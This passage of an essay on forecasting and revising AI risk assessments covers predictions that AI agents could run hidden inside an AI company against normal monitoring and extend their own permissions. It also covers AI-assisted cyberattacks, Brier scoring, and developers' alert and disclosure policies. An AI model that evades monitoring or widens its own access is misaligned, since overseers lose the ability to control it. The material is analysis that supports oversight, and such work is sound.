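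| Cotra: within six months, agents will likely be able to run unauthorised and unnoticed inside an AI company | A probability and a test | By the end of February 2027, agents stay hidden for a week in at least 1 of 20 trials against normal monitoring (70%) |
| AI companies: a major AI catastrophe, probably a cyberattack, within 6 to 12 months | A probability and a measure of damage | By 9 October 2027, an AI-assisted attack cuts off power, water or banking for a million people for a day (30%) |

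The February date for open models comes from a finding by the UK AI Security Institute. Hiscott and colleagues report that the institute found these models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on hacking. Cotra also wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. That may fairly describe how alarming the attack was, but no later measurement could show that it was really 30% of the way there.

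People can score a forecaster over many predictions if each is given as a probability. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If no catastrophe happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% score 0.0001 and 0.000001. Both scores look excellent, so a forecaster's average should come mostly from questions whose answers are in real doubt.

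In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) treats the companies' warning of a cyberattack as the latest in thirty years of failed predictions. That record is a good reason to doubt anyone who is confident of a disaster within a year. But thirty years without such a disaster can't rule out a yearly risk as high as 9.5%, and earlier attackers didn't have today's AI agents.

A useful prediction should also be one that rival views disagree on. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical and that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable technology. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, has integrated AI into its combat and daily operations. This contradicts the idea that terrorists aren't using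 AI, but it fits the claim that they adopt whatever is cheap and easy to use. A more informative test would be whether a group uses AI to complete a technical step it had previously failed to complete.

### A routine for revising an assessment

An assessor can build these checks into the work from the start:

1. Record every assumption that the rating depends on, including dull ones such as "the filter is switched on".
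2. For each assumption, name the observation that would change the rating, before looking at any new evidence.
3. Set a review date, and list the events that would bring it forward, such as a new model, wider access or a near miss.
4. Publish corrections that give the old rating, the new one and the assumption that failed.

Here is how the power supplier might do the first two steps:

| Assumption | Observation that would change the rating |
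|---|---|
| One in ten office intrusions reaches the control network | At least four of the next ten do, at similar suppliers |
| Staff catch 60% of intruders in the control network | They catch seven or fewer in 20 realistic drills |
| The agent can't extend its own permissions | It does so once, in a test or in use |
| A filter checks every instruction to the agent | The logs contain one instruction that the filter didn't check |

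Testing the assumed intrusion and detection rates takes several observations, because a few bad results could be luck. If those rates are right, the results in the table had only about a 1% and a 2% chance of occurring, respectively. A single counterexample is enough to disprove either of the other two assumptions, because they allow no exceptions.

The supplier should also decide who can stop the agent and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the evaluation continued, whereas under a rule like that, staff would pause it if they were still unsure, but false alarms will interrupt useful work.

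At each review, the assessor should judge old claims by their original wording. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The company says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold, though the models might well have met the old one. The new wording may be better, but a reader who sees only the current result could miss that the models have become more dangerous.

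Publishing corrections doesn't always damage a developer's reputation, though developers may fear it will. Anthropic's August report slightly improved Mowshowitz's opinion of the company, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad but not such full disclosure. He was assuming that Anthropic hadn't left out the worst. The company did redact one incident completely. But Claude, which Anthropic had asked to review the draft, considered that incident among the most informative about alignment and argued that a less detailed account was possible. Even when a developer can't describe an incident, it can usually say which assumption failed and how the rating changed.
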